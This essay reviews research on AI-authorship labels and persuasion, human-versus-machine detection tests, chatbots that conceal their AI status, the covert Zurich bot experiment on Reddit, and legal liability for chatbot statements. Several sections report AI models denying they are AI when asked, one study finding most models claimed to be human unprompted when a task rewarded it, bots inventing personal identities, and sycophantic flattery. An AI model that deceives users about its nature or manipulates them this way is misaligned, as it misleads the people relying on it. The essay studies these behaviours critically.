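*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from July 2024 in which 1,601 Americans were given a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels did not significantly affect this increase or how accurate people thought the message was. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those given the human label.

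The messages did about one point better under the human label than under the AI label, and the margin of error allows for a real advantage of nearly three points. So the experiment rules out a large penalty for the AI label but not a small one. Older participants reacted about three points worse to the AI label.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a British experiment in which 3,861 adults saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice slightly lowered ratings of the article's accuracy, by 0.16 on a five-point scale, and interest in learning more, by 0.10 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for a basic income or on general worries about misinformation.

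The sample was more than twice as large as the American one and was drawn at random from British addresses, so the drop in perceived accuracy is probably real. It may not last, though, because it was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that some of it came from unfamiliarity. Support for a basic income depends largely on values people held before they read the article, and they can doubt its accuracy without changing their minds.

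People chatting with a bot may learn nothing new from a label that identifies it as an AI. In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it identified the speaker as an AI. In a third group, which saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions quoted on it, including the instruction to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

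Between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including the one with no notice, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group with no notice remembered seeing one. So the experiment shows how people react when they already know they are talking to an AI and then learn what it is trying to do, not how they react on learning that a pharmacist they trusted was software.

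Their reaction to the instructions seems sensible. A speaker who wants agreement picks the facts that favour its side, so a listener should expect a good case from it even for a bad policy. In Bayes' theorem, this means f is high. People discount a salesman's facts for the same reason, without having to think any of them are false. But the card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell how much of the discount was for having an aim and how much was for hiding it. The same group also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

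Knowing about a speaker's faults doesn't always help listeners resist its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study with 2,610 participants of a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A basic AI notice made no measurable difference. Stronger warnings, about the flattery or its impact, made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, but hardly changed how far its advice swayed them. Warnings about political bias seem to work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that they made a chatbot less persuasive and also slightly lowered people's trust in chatbots generally. One possible reason is that people know which way to correct for a political bias, whereas someone told she is right has to work out whether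 the chatbot would have said so anyway.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Two experiments on false beliefs used nearly the same method and got different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels.

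The label "expert" doesn't specify that the speaker is human. In their final comments, 45% of the participants who saw that label clearly described the speaker as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who had detected the AI didn't change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when presented as an AI or as a human. Their 554 participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory for three rounds with about two-thirds of them, introduced either as an AI or as a human (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). It discussed an unrelated topic with the rest, who served as a control group. To make the human more convincing, the researchers added delays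 and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human one, and hardly changed in the control group. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group. People who see through a trick may well be harder to persuade. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the group's average drop from 13 points to about 9. That is a pessimistic assumption, and even then the drop would still be slightly larger with the human label.

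Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is their health, and that they have become warier in general since the earlier experiment. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. They were probably not deferring to greater expertise, because a trainee social worker is not an authority on vaccines.

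This is the best evidence that hiding the fact that a speaker is a chatbot can leave people with more accurate beliefs. It also means that anyone using a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory has a reason to hide that fact. The moral objection to deceiving the listener is the same in both cases.

### Arguments and bare claims

Most of these experiments measure persuasion by messages that give reasons. Someone who reads that colleges earn a fortune from unpaid athletes can judge whether that is a good reason to pay the athletes, whoever made the argument. A patient who is told "Yes, at that dose" can judge only the speaker's reliability and perhaps the speaker's willingness to take responsibility for the answer. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based messages may be especially resistant to labels. Labels could therefore have a large effect on testimony even if an experiment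 finds no effect on arguments.

The distinction isn't entirely clear, because the arguments also contained facts that few participants could check. Anyone persuaded by a statistic about college sport was trusting the author. If an AI label greatly reduced that trust, the labeled arguments should have been somewhat less persuasive. But Gallegos and colleagues had also told GPT-4o to use expert endorsements, so readers may have trusted the experts in the message instead of its author.

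*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment in which about 1,050 people rated medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the human's advice as more reliable and empathetic than the AI's, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but no easier to understand. They rated the joint advice no higher than the AI's. A second experiment found the same pattern. If a pharmacist checks a chatbot's drafts and tells his patients so, they may therefore discount the advice as heavily as if nobody had checked it.

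Even on health, the evidence is mixed. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) lists earlier studies in which people trusted AI more than humans and others in which they trusted it less. Some of these studies compared texts actually written by an AI or a person, while others changed only the label. People can prefer an AI's clear, thorough answer and still rate it lower after learning that an AI wrote it.

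*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* found that people initially preferred an AI's advice in 27% of ethical dilemmas. That rose to 47% once the advice's high quality was evident, and to 53.7% when the researchers also withheld the source. Evidence of quality therefore made about three times as much difference as hiding the label, which supports publishing an AI's test results alongside its label.

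Trusting an article less because it is labelled as AI-written can be reasonable rather than prejudiced. The researchers know that the text is the same under both labels, but each participant sees only one. If she has reason to think that AI articles contain more errors than journalists' articles, she ought to trust an article labelled as AI-written less, even if this one is accurate. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the point that a source label tells people an item's category but gives no evidence about the item itself. Whether it is reasonable to trust a labelled article less depends on how accurate articles in that category are and what the reader has been able to learn about them.

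The effect of an AI label also depends on what appears alongside it. The same paper recounts an experiment in which Jakesch and others presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of the two, a result they call the Replicant Effect. The paper also describes research finding that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more credible. If this holds for AI labels too, each pharmacy that labels its chatbot makes other pharmacies' unlabelled chatbots seem more human.

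A test of trust in testimony itself would need answers given without supporting reasons, as in the patient's case. Researchers could ask pharmacists and chatbots whether certain drugs are safe to combine, and request replies of a few words. Many of the replies would be identical, so researchers could show the same words under either label without lying. Participants would estimate the chance that a combination was safe, read the reply and estimate again, and they would be paid more for accurate estimates. Some would see only the label. Others would also learn that the speaker, whether pharmacist or chatbot, had correctly identified 80% of safe combinations and 80% of dangerous ones. If only reliability matters, someone in this second group who started at 50% should move to 80% after either speaker says the combination is safe.

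Another group could learn that the pharmacy accepted full liability for the answer. Liability is ordinarily a sign that a speaker has taken care, but participants who already knew and believed the record would need such signs much less. If they still believed the answer more when the pharmacy accepted liability for it, they would be treating that assurance as a reason in its own right, much as assurance theorists say they should.

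In *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer, Loi and Christen asked people how much they trusted an AI and a human with the same capacities. About half trusted the two equally, and the results varied a good deal between domains.

How people respond doesn't establish how they should respond. The half who trusted one speaker more than the other may have been prejudiced, or they may have noticed a real difference that the description of the speakers' capacities left out, such as whether anyone would be held responsible for a mistake. We can't tell which by counting them. Even a response that everyone shared could be wrong, as it would be if everyone believed a chatbot that approved dangerous combinations of drugs.

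### Comfort from an AI

Labels more consistently affect how people receive sympathy. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and got replies written by AI. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also rated a reply lower if they suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI.

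People can rate an AI's words highly and still prefer sympathy from a human. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found that outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written them. The paper also describes a study in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but once both were accurately labeled, people felt about equally heard. Yet people tend to choose human sympathy when given the choice, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates.

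It isn't irrational for listeners to care more about the AI label when they receive an apology than when they receive a factual answer. When a patient asks about her drugs, the label is at most a clue to whether the answer is true. But if she complains about getting the wrong pills and receives an apology, the label bears directly on whether anyone is sorry. A record of excellent apologies wouldn't help, because she doubts that there is a feeling behind this one.

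### Admitting to AI's help

People can also lose trust in someone who discloses using AI for their work. *The Transparency Dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, examines this effect across many kinds of task. Their university's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only done the proofreading. It fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI.

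Because disclosing AI use can lose trust, people have a reason to keep quiet unless they are likely to be found out. If a designer would lose twice as much of her clients' trust by being found out as by disclosing, and their trust is all she cares about, she does better by saying nothing as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. A rule requiring everyone to disclose would at least stop her from losing work to rivals who keep quiet.

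Admitting to AI use doesn't always reduce trust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports two experiments in which people exchanged messages and then played trust games for real money. Players mostly did not trust partners less, or punish them, for admitting that AI had helped write their messages. Perhaps they already assumed that others used it. Another possible reason is that players had no duty to write their messages unaided, whereas a professor who has AI do the grading may seem to be shirking part of the job.

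In these cases, people are judging the person who used the AI as well as the words. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of research on journalism, finds a similar pattern. AI authorship mostly had no effect on a story's credibility, or an effect that depended on circumstances, but it was more likely to reduce trust in the outlet or the production process. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes some readers who expect a machine to be more accurate because it has no emotions, and others who distrust it because it has no moral judgement. If the pharmacy labels its chatbot, some patients may believe the answer as readily as before but think less of the pharmacy for not employing someone to give it.

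### Whether people think a machine can lie

Most non-philosophers seem to think that an AI can lie, although many philosophers deny that a chatbot can assert anything, which would normally mean that it can't lie. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others he is an advanced robot. When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. They also blamed the human and the robot almost equally.

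In other versions, the manager had left without Ken knowing, so what Ken told the guest was accidentally true. Even then, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. People apparently care more about what the speaker was trying to do than about whether the statement was false.

However, participants read that Ken can make his own decisions and "thinks" the manager is in, so they didn't have to decide whether a machine can have beliefs or intentions. A philosopher who denies that today's chatbots assert anything could still agree that Ken lied. The questions about blame also concerned only Ken, so participants couldn't blame the hotel for installing him.

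In later work, Kneer, Loi and Christen found that people hold human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, but blame the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. If the patient thinks this way, she will shift some of the blame she would have placed on a careless pharmacist to whoever put the chatbot on the website, which is roughly what philosophers who worry about unaccountable machines would want.

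People differ in how far they hold an AI responsible. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, about 30% of participants described chatbots as unconscious machines incapable of real understanding or moral responsibility. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. It also points out that an AI is a convenient target, because blaming it doesn't harm it and carries no risk of wronging an innocent person. A company might therefore gain from giving its chatbot a name and a personality, if customers then direct some of their anger at the character. Kneer similarly worries that people who use machines to deceive will get less blame than they deserve.

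A machine can also mislead without lying. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study of 498 people in which some read about a robot that lied, some about one that hid a capacity it had, and some about one that appeared to have a capacity or inner state it lacked. People judged the hidden capacity the most deceptive and approved of it least. Similarly, the patient might mind Dan's false sympathy less than discovering that he had kept a permanent record of what she said about her drinking.

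Less is known about what people think a listener may demand of a machine. John Turri found evidence that people don't ordinarily let eavesdroppers challenge a speaker, but he studied conversations between humans. He also argues, in *Evidence and Argument*, that the way people ordinarily make and judge assertions shows that we should assert only what we know. Researchers could ask participants whether the patient may tell a chatbot to justify "Yes, at that dose", and whether her sister should take her doubts to the chatbot, the pharmacy or nobody. The answers would show whether people think the patient has been told something or has read an instrument. Kneer now leads a project on such norms. According to its summary, HERA's *NIHAI*, studies comparing what people expect of chatbots and of human speakers are still in progress.

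One finding in the summary bears on hidden chatbots. Kürthy and Kneer asked people which stories counted as fake news, and varied whether the stories were true and whether they were deceptive about their source. People were more likely to call a story fake if it was false or if it was deceptive about its source, and the deception could matter even when the story was true. Many people seem to consider a true report faulty if it carries a false name.

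That may help explain why people ask for labels that often do little to change their beliefs. Most of the Americans whom Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi surveyed wanted providers to tell them about using AI in their care. The patient could agree with them and still believe a labelled answer as much as an unlabelled one. She might want the label to decide what to tell the pharmacy about herself, or whether to ask to speak to a person.

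## AI speakers taken for people: field cases and tests

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience recordings of phone calls made by an experimental assistant called Duplex. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reports that Duplex chatted with a hair salon's receptionist and copied the "ums" and "hmms" of human speech. According to Fortune (2018), the people who answered the calls apparently did not know they were talking to software. The audience cheered, but the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had hidden the bot and added hesitations to deceive the listener. Google soon promised to build disclosure into Duplex.

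In ordinary use, Duplex would say little that was false, since a real client wants a table and the restaurant gains a customer. So the objection can't have been that receptionists would be misled about bookings. Scientific American reports that Duplex later opened its calls by introducing itself as the Google Assistant, but kept the "umms". A receptionist who hears that introduction can listen to the human-sounding voice without taking it for a person, which suggests that the hesitations were objectionable mainly because Duplex had not identified itself.

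### The experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, using accounts that looked like ordinary members'. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts their view. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, puts the forum's membership at 3.8 million. After hearing from the researchers, the moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025.

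According to their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three methods. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, the models also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. In all three, the software drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best one. A researcher read each comment to check that it was not harmful.

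The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. After dropping posts that were no longer on the forum, the researchers analysed 478. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, replies based on the post alone 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. All three methods did much better than human commenters, who won one about 3% of the time. Personalising replies by guessing details about the poster made almost no difference compared with using the post alone.

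The size of that advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest, because more than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis. The Decoder gives a different count of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8% per comment. That count probably includes follow-up comments in the same discussions, so both figures may be right. Even 8% is well above the rate for people. But every AI reply was unlabelled, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the AI made the replies more persuasive. In most laboratory studies, labelling an argument as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive.

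The anger was mostly about the identities the accounts had assumed, which the write-up doesn't mention. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the moderators, the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators called the experiment unauthorised and complained to the university. They said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but that these researchers had manipulated members instead of just observing them. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test of its models' persuasiveness, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

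In reply, the researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After investigating the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university later said that the results would not be published and that it was looking into how the researchers had carried out the work. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

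### Invented lives

People who condemn the experiment often treat two complaints as one, that the commenters were AIs and that they lied about their lives. A graduate student who typed "I am a sexual assault survivor" when he wasn't one would have deceived the forum just as badly. An AI can also join a debate without inventing a past. In one sample reply from the write-up, an AI argues that paying some teachers more would make the teacher shortage worse, and readers can judge that argument without knowing who wrote it.

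The invented histories worked differently, because they served as evidence. If a man says that he is Black and opposes Black Lives Matter, he shows that at least one Black man holds that view, and his reasons may carry more weight because he has lived with the issue. When no such man exists, the reader has no such evidence, and the same would be true of made-up veterans' testimony. In these comments, then, the hidden AI was not telling the truth, so we can learn little from them about whether the patient has a complaint against a pharmacy whose chatbot answered her correctly.

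One of the forum's moderators treated the two complaints separately. He cited both the forum's rule against AI comments and Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, and said the bots had claimed identities that were "manifestly untrue". The researchers' apology mentioned only the forum's rule. Their main excuse doesn't cover the false identities either. Perhaps they couldn't have run the study with a label on every comment, but they could have told the models not to invent personal histories, and that wouldn't have revealed the experiment.

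The human review makes this worse, because a researcher read every comment before it was posted and approved each invented history. The university could identify that person and the lead researcher, so somebody was answerable for the words, but the members didn't know who.

Even if the accounts had never claimed any identity, members would still have had a fair complaint about the AI. In one respect, it would have been a better complaint than that of a patient who opens an unmarked chat window, because a forum rule gave members reason to expect people. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, calls the replies "unrequested and undisclosed". "Undisclosed" seems right, but "unrequested" seems only partly right, since members had asked for counterarguments, though not from software.

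Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, was more worried about the forum itself. She asked whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report said they would stop letting anyone online change their mind if AI replies became common. Another couldn't see why it mattered who wrote the words, since everyone on the forum used a pseudonym. That is a fair point about arguments, but a pseudonymous person who describes an assault is still claiming that it happened.

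### Telling people from machines

According to the write-up, members never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because people don't voice every suspicion. Tests in which people try to pick out the machine are more informative.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the format Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers gave it a character to play. Guessing would give 50%, so judges found it more convincing than the real people. They picked it only 36% of the time when it had no character to play. In 15-minute tests, judges picked GPT-5 with a character 59% of the time.

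Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, did no better than the others. The most successful judges said something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing a chatbot. A patient messaging a pharmacist about her blood pressure is unlikely to test the pharmacist this way. The judges also knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine, which she would not know. But a company that installs a chatbot may not tell it to play a character, and the results for chatbots without one suggest that she would then have a better chance of noticing that she was talking to a machine.

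In 36 Finnish-language games reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), judges trying to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, judges who can pick the human two times in three might well get a score like this. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to do worse in Finnish, because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language that models mostly learn from. Judges who went by style, and especially by slang, were wrong more often than right. Slang used to be a sign of a human author, but models can now produce it on request. Questions about memories and feelings, or about the known limits of AI, worked somewhat better.

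Speech gives listeners more clues than text does. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 28 people hold short conversations with nine speech systems and played the recordings to 397 listeners. The listeners took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems spoke coherently, but regular rhythms, misplaced stress and a lack of fillers such as "um", which Google had added to Duplex, revealed that they were machines. Familiarity with AI helped, unlike in the typed tests. The most experienced listeners were right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%. The listeners finished their judgments in September 2025, and newer systems may do better.

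Listeners are much worse at recognizing an AI voice when it only has to read a sentence aloud. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people single sentences from real speakers and from AI copies of their voices. Listeners judged the copies to be human 58% of the time and the real speakers 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away some of what makes real speakers sound human. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners did slightly better, correctly identifying 67.4% of real clips and 60.8% of cloned ones. At those rates, if half of all clips are clones, a clip that a listener judges to be real has only about a 63% chance of being real.

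Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that people should be much less confident that the strangers they meet online are human. That seems right for typed conversation. A patient can't protect herself by reading Dan's messages more closely, and if she relies on his typing mistakes, she may become more certain that he is a real person.

### Asking the speaker

A listener could ask the speaker whether it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues treat an honest answer to that question as a behaviour that researchers can measure, like accuracy. They put 20 versions of the question to six text models under four kinds of standing instructions. These described a helpful assistant, a human character, a human character that the model must never drop, or a human character with an order not to reveal that it was an AI. They counted only a clear admission as disclosure, so an evasive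 reply scored the same as a lie.

As plain assistants, most of the models admitted to being AIs nearly every time. When given a human name and age, most admitted it less than half the time, although nobody had told them to hide it. When the instructions did tell them to hide it, every text model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Even with an added instruction always to disclose when asked, the rate for models told to hide it stayed below 25%. So a pharmacy that names its chatbot Dan to seem friendly may get a chatbot that doesn't admit to being an AI when asked, even if no one at the pharmacy wanted that.

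Those questions came from researchers, and real customers don't all talk that way. In *RealityTest* (2026), a follow-up from the same British institute, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard the start of a conversation and supplied the next line, trying to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of their replies included a direct question about this. Some people instead asked whether the speaker was married, or suggested a video call. Over a third of the replies contained no explicit test. Some of these people were looking for clues in less obvious ways, and others broke off the conversation. People were less direct in dating conversations, perhaps because a real match might take offence. These participants had been told to find out, so ordinary customers would presumably ask even less often, which limits how much a rule about direct questions can protect them.

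The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models that were playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so training can make a large difference. But the wording of the question mattered even more than the model. A patient who gets a vague reply might benefit from asking again in different words. That won't help much if the company has told the model to hide that it is an AI, since a single sentence of instruction cut disclosure to between 3% and 27% in the models that had disclosed most often.

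In all these tests, a person had at least given the model a role to play. Wynne (2026), in *Is This a Bot?*, also tested whether models pretend to be human when it would help them complete a task but nobody has told them to hide anything. All eight flagship models concealed that they were AIs when explicitly told to, and seven also claimed to be human without such instructions when the task rewarded it.

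The second result is more troubling for the patient. If Dan denies being an AI because the pharmacy told him to, the pharmacy has lied to her. But if patients book vaccinations more readily with a human, a chatbot assigned to persuade them to book might make the same denial without anyone at the pharmacy having thought of it. She is equally misled, but the pharmacy's fault is then closer to negligence, because now that researchers have reported the behaviour, a pharmacy can test for it before putting the chatbot on its website. The task was designed to reward the pretence, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary customer service.

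### Cases that came to light

Duplex and the Zurich experiment became public because the people responsible disclosed them. Google was proud of its software, and the researchers had planned to reveal their study once it was over. A pharmacy that has invented Dan has no reason to tell anyone, so the known cases show that concealment happens and can last for months on a busy forum, but not how common it is. Surveys can't easily measure that either. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 British adults, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. Some of them may have been dealing with a real person, and anyone a chatbot had fooled completely would not have reported being unsure.

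Known cases also show that people get angry when they find out that a speaker was an AI, but not exactly what wronged them. Duplex had no invented life story, so the reaction to it is some evidence that people object to a hidden AI as such. But Tufekci complained about both the failure to disclose the AI and its fake hesitations, and she had been following the demonstration, not answering the phone at the salon. On Reddit, the AI authorship came with false biographies, guesses about members' private characteristics, a broken rule and an experiment to which nobody had consented. Many members would probably still have been angry if any one of these had been absent, so we can't tell from their anger how much the AI alone contributed.

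A better-designed study could vary these features separately if its participants agreed beforehand to some deception. Another reader of Retraction Watch's report suggests a way to ask for that agreement, based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that a community can consent to a type of secret without learning the details. The reader suspects that the forum would have said no. But researchers could ask separately about AI replies that contain only arguments and AI replies that include invented life stories, and members might well accept only the first.

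## What the law requires: who answers for a machine's words, and when it must say what it is

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells the patient "Yes, at that dose", but the combination is dangerous and she ends up in hospital. She can't sue Dan, because he doesn't exist. The pharmacy might argue that it never told her anything, since software chose the words and nobody at the pharmacy saw them. Companies have tried versions of this argument in court. Philosophers had already worked out the reply that the chatbot speaks as a proxy for whoever deployed it.

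### Speaking for someone else

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, separates two parts of an author's role, producing the content and being responsible for it. A program that writes driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk produces sentences that perhaps nobody has ever considered, so their content comes from the program. But Nickel thinks it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion. If anyone is responsible for the words, it must be a person or a company. Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and lets her choose the brand. If someone asks why he bought that flour, the father has to answer.

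Nickel thinks that law and convention partly settle who is responsible for what a machine says, and that companies may exploit any uncertainty. In one example, an airline's ticket-selling program fails to include a recent price rise, and the airline claims that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. Nickel also thinks a machine can be insincere in a sense. If a coffee chain pays engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops while claiming to give the fastest route, the directions are insincere by design, whatever goes on inside the system. The same would be true of a pharmacy chatbot instructed to hide a recall.

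In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) set stricter conditions. A tax official who writes that you owe Missouri $198 makes a demand on the state's behalf. The official doesn't need the elaborate intentions that Grice required of speakers, but must have authority and stay within what the state is already committed to. Green and Michel think a capable enough machine could do the same, and imagine a police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks for their reasons and chooses between a warning and a fine. They doubt that a simple system for posting speeding tickets asserts anything, because it lacks beliefs and objectives.

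The condition about commitments causes a problem when the patient most needs someone to take responsibility for the answer. The pharmacy has presumably committed itself to what the drug leaflets say. If the chatbot contradicts them, it has exceeded its remit, and on a strict reading of the condition, nobody has asserted the false answer. Nickel's looser version handles this case better, because the law can hold the pharmacy responsible for mistakes it never intended.

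Löhr accepts the proxy theory for simple purchases. If Amazon's Alexa orders socks when you asked for chocolate, Amazon owes you an apology. But Löhr also imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technician finds no defect and reminds her that the manual warned of mistakes while the device was learning. Löhr concludes that no human or company is answerable for the failure. Yet the owner can hardly describe it without saying that Alexa agreed to do something and didn't. We must then either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or accept that they don't really speak and that we have no good words for what they do.

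In this example, Amazon escapes responsibility largely because its manual told buyers to expect mistakes, but a court could decide that the warning isn't enough. The way we address a machine also doesn't show that it owes us anything, since people swear at printers too. Löhr has a better point about explanations. Amazon can refund the owner, but it may be unable to tell her why Alexa left the oven off, whereas she could at least ask a person why they broke a promise.

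### Companies and their chatbots

Something close to Nickel's airline example happened in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, and linked to a page that contradicted this advice. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

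Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an email list for lawyers, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Low (2024), replying on the list, quoted the passage that has made the decision famous. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered the chatbot simply part of the website. This view treats the chatbot more like a page of text than a proxy speaker, but the airline was responsible for the chatbot's information either way.

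A German court considered the argument from autonomy in more detail. The chatbot on a beauty-treatment company's website said that the company's two managing directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training. When asked for their specialist title, the chatbot gave one that doesn't exist. A consumer association sued. The company replied that no human decision lay behind the answers, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, and that the chatbot's training material had contained no such claim.

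The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026. It compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as its operator's own conduct. The operator of such a program chooses to offer it, even though nobody decides on each contract. The court also considered the company's control over the chatbot sufficient, because the company easily fixed the problem once the association complained, by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the word for "specialist". According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June, and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

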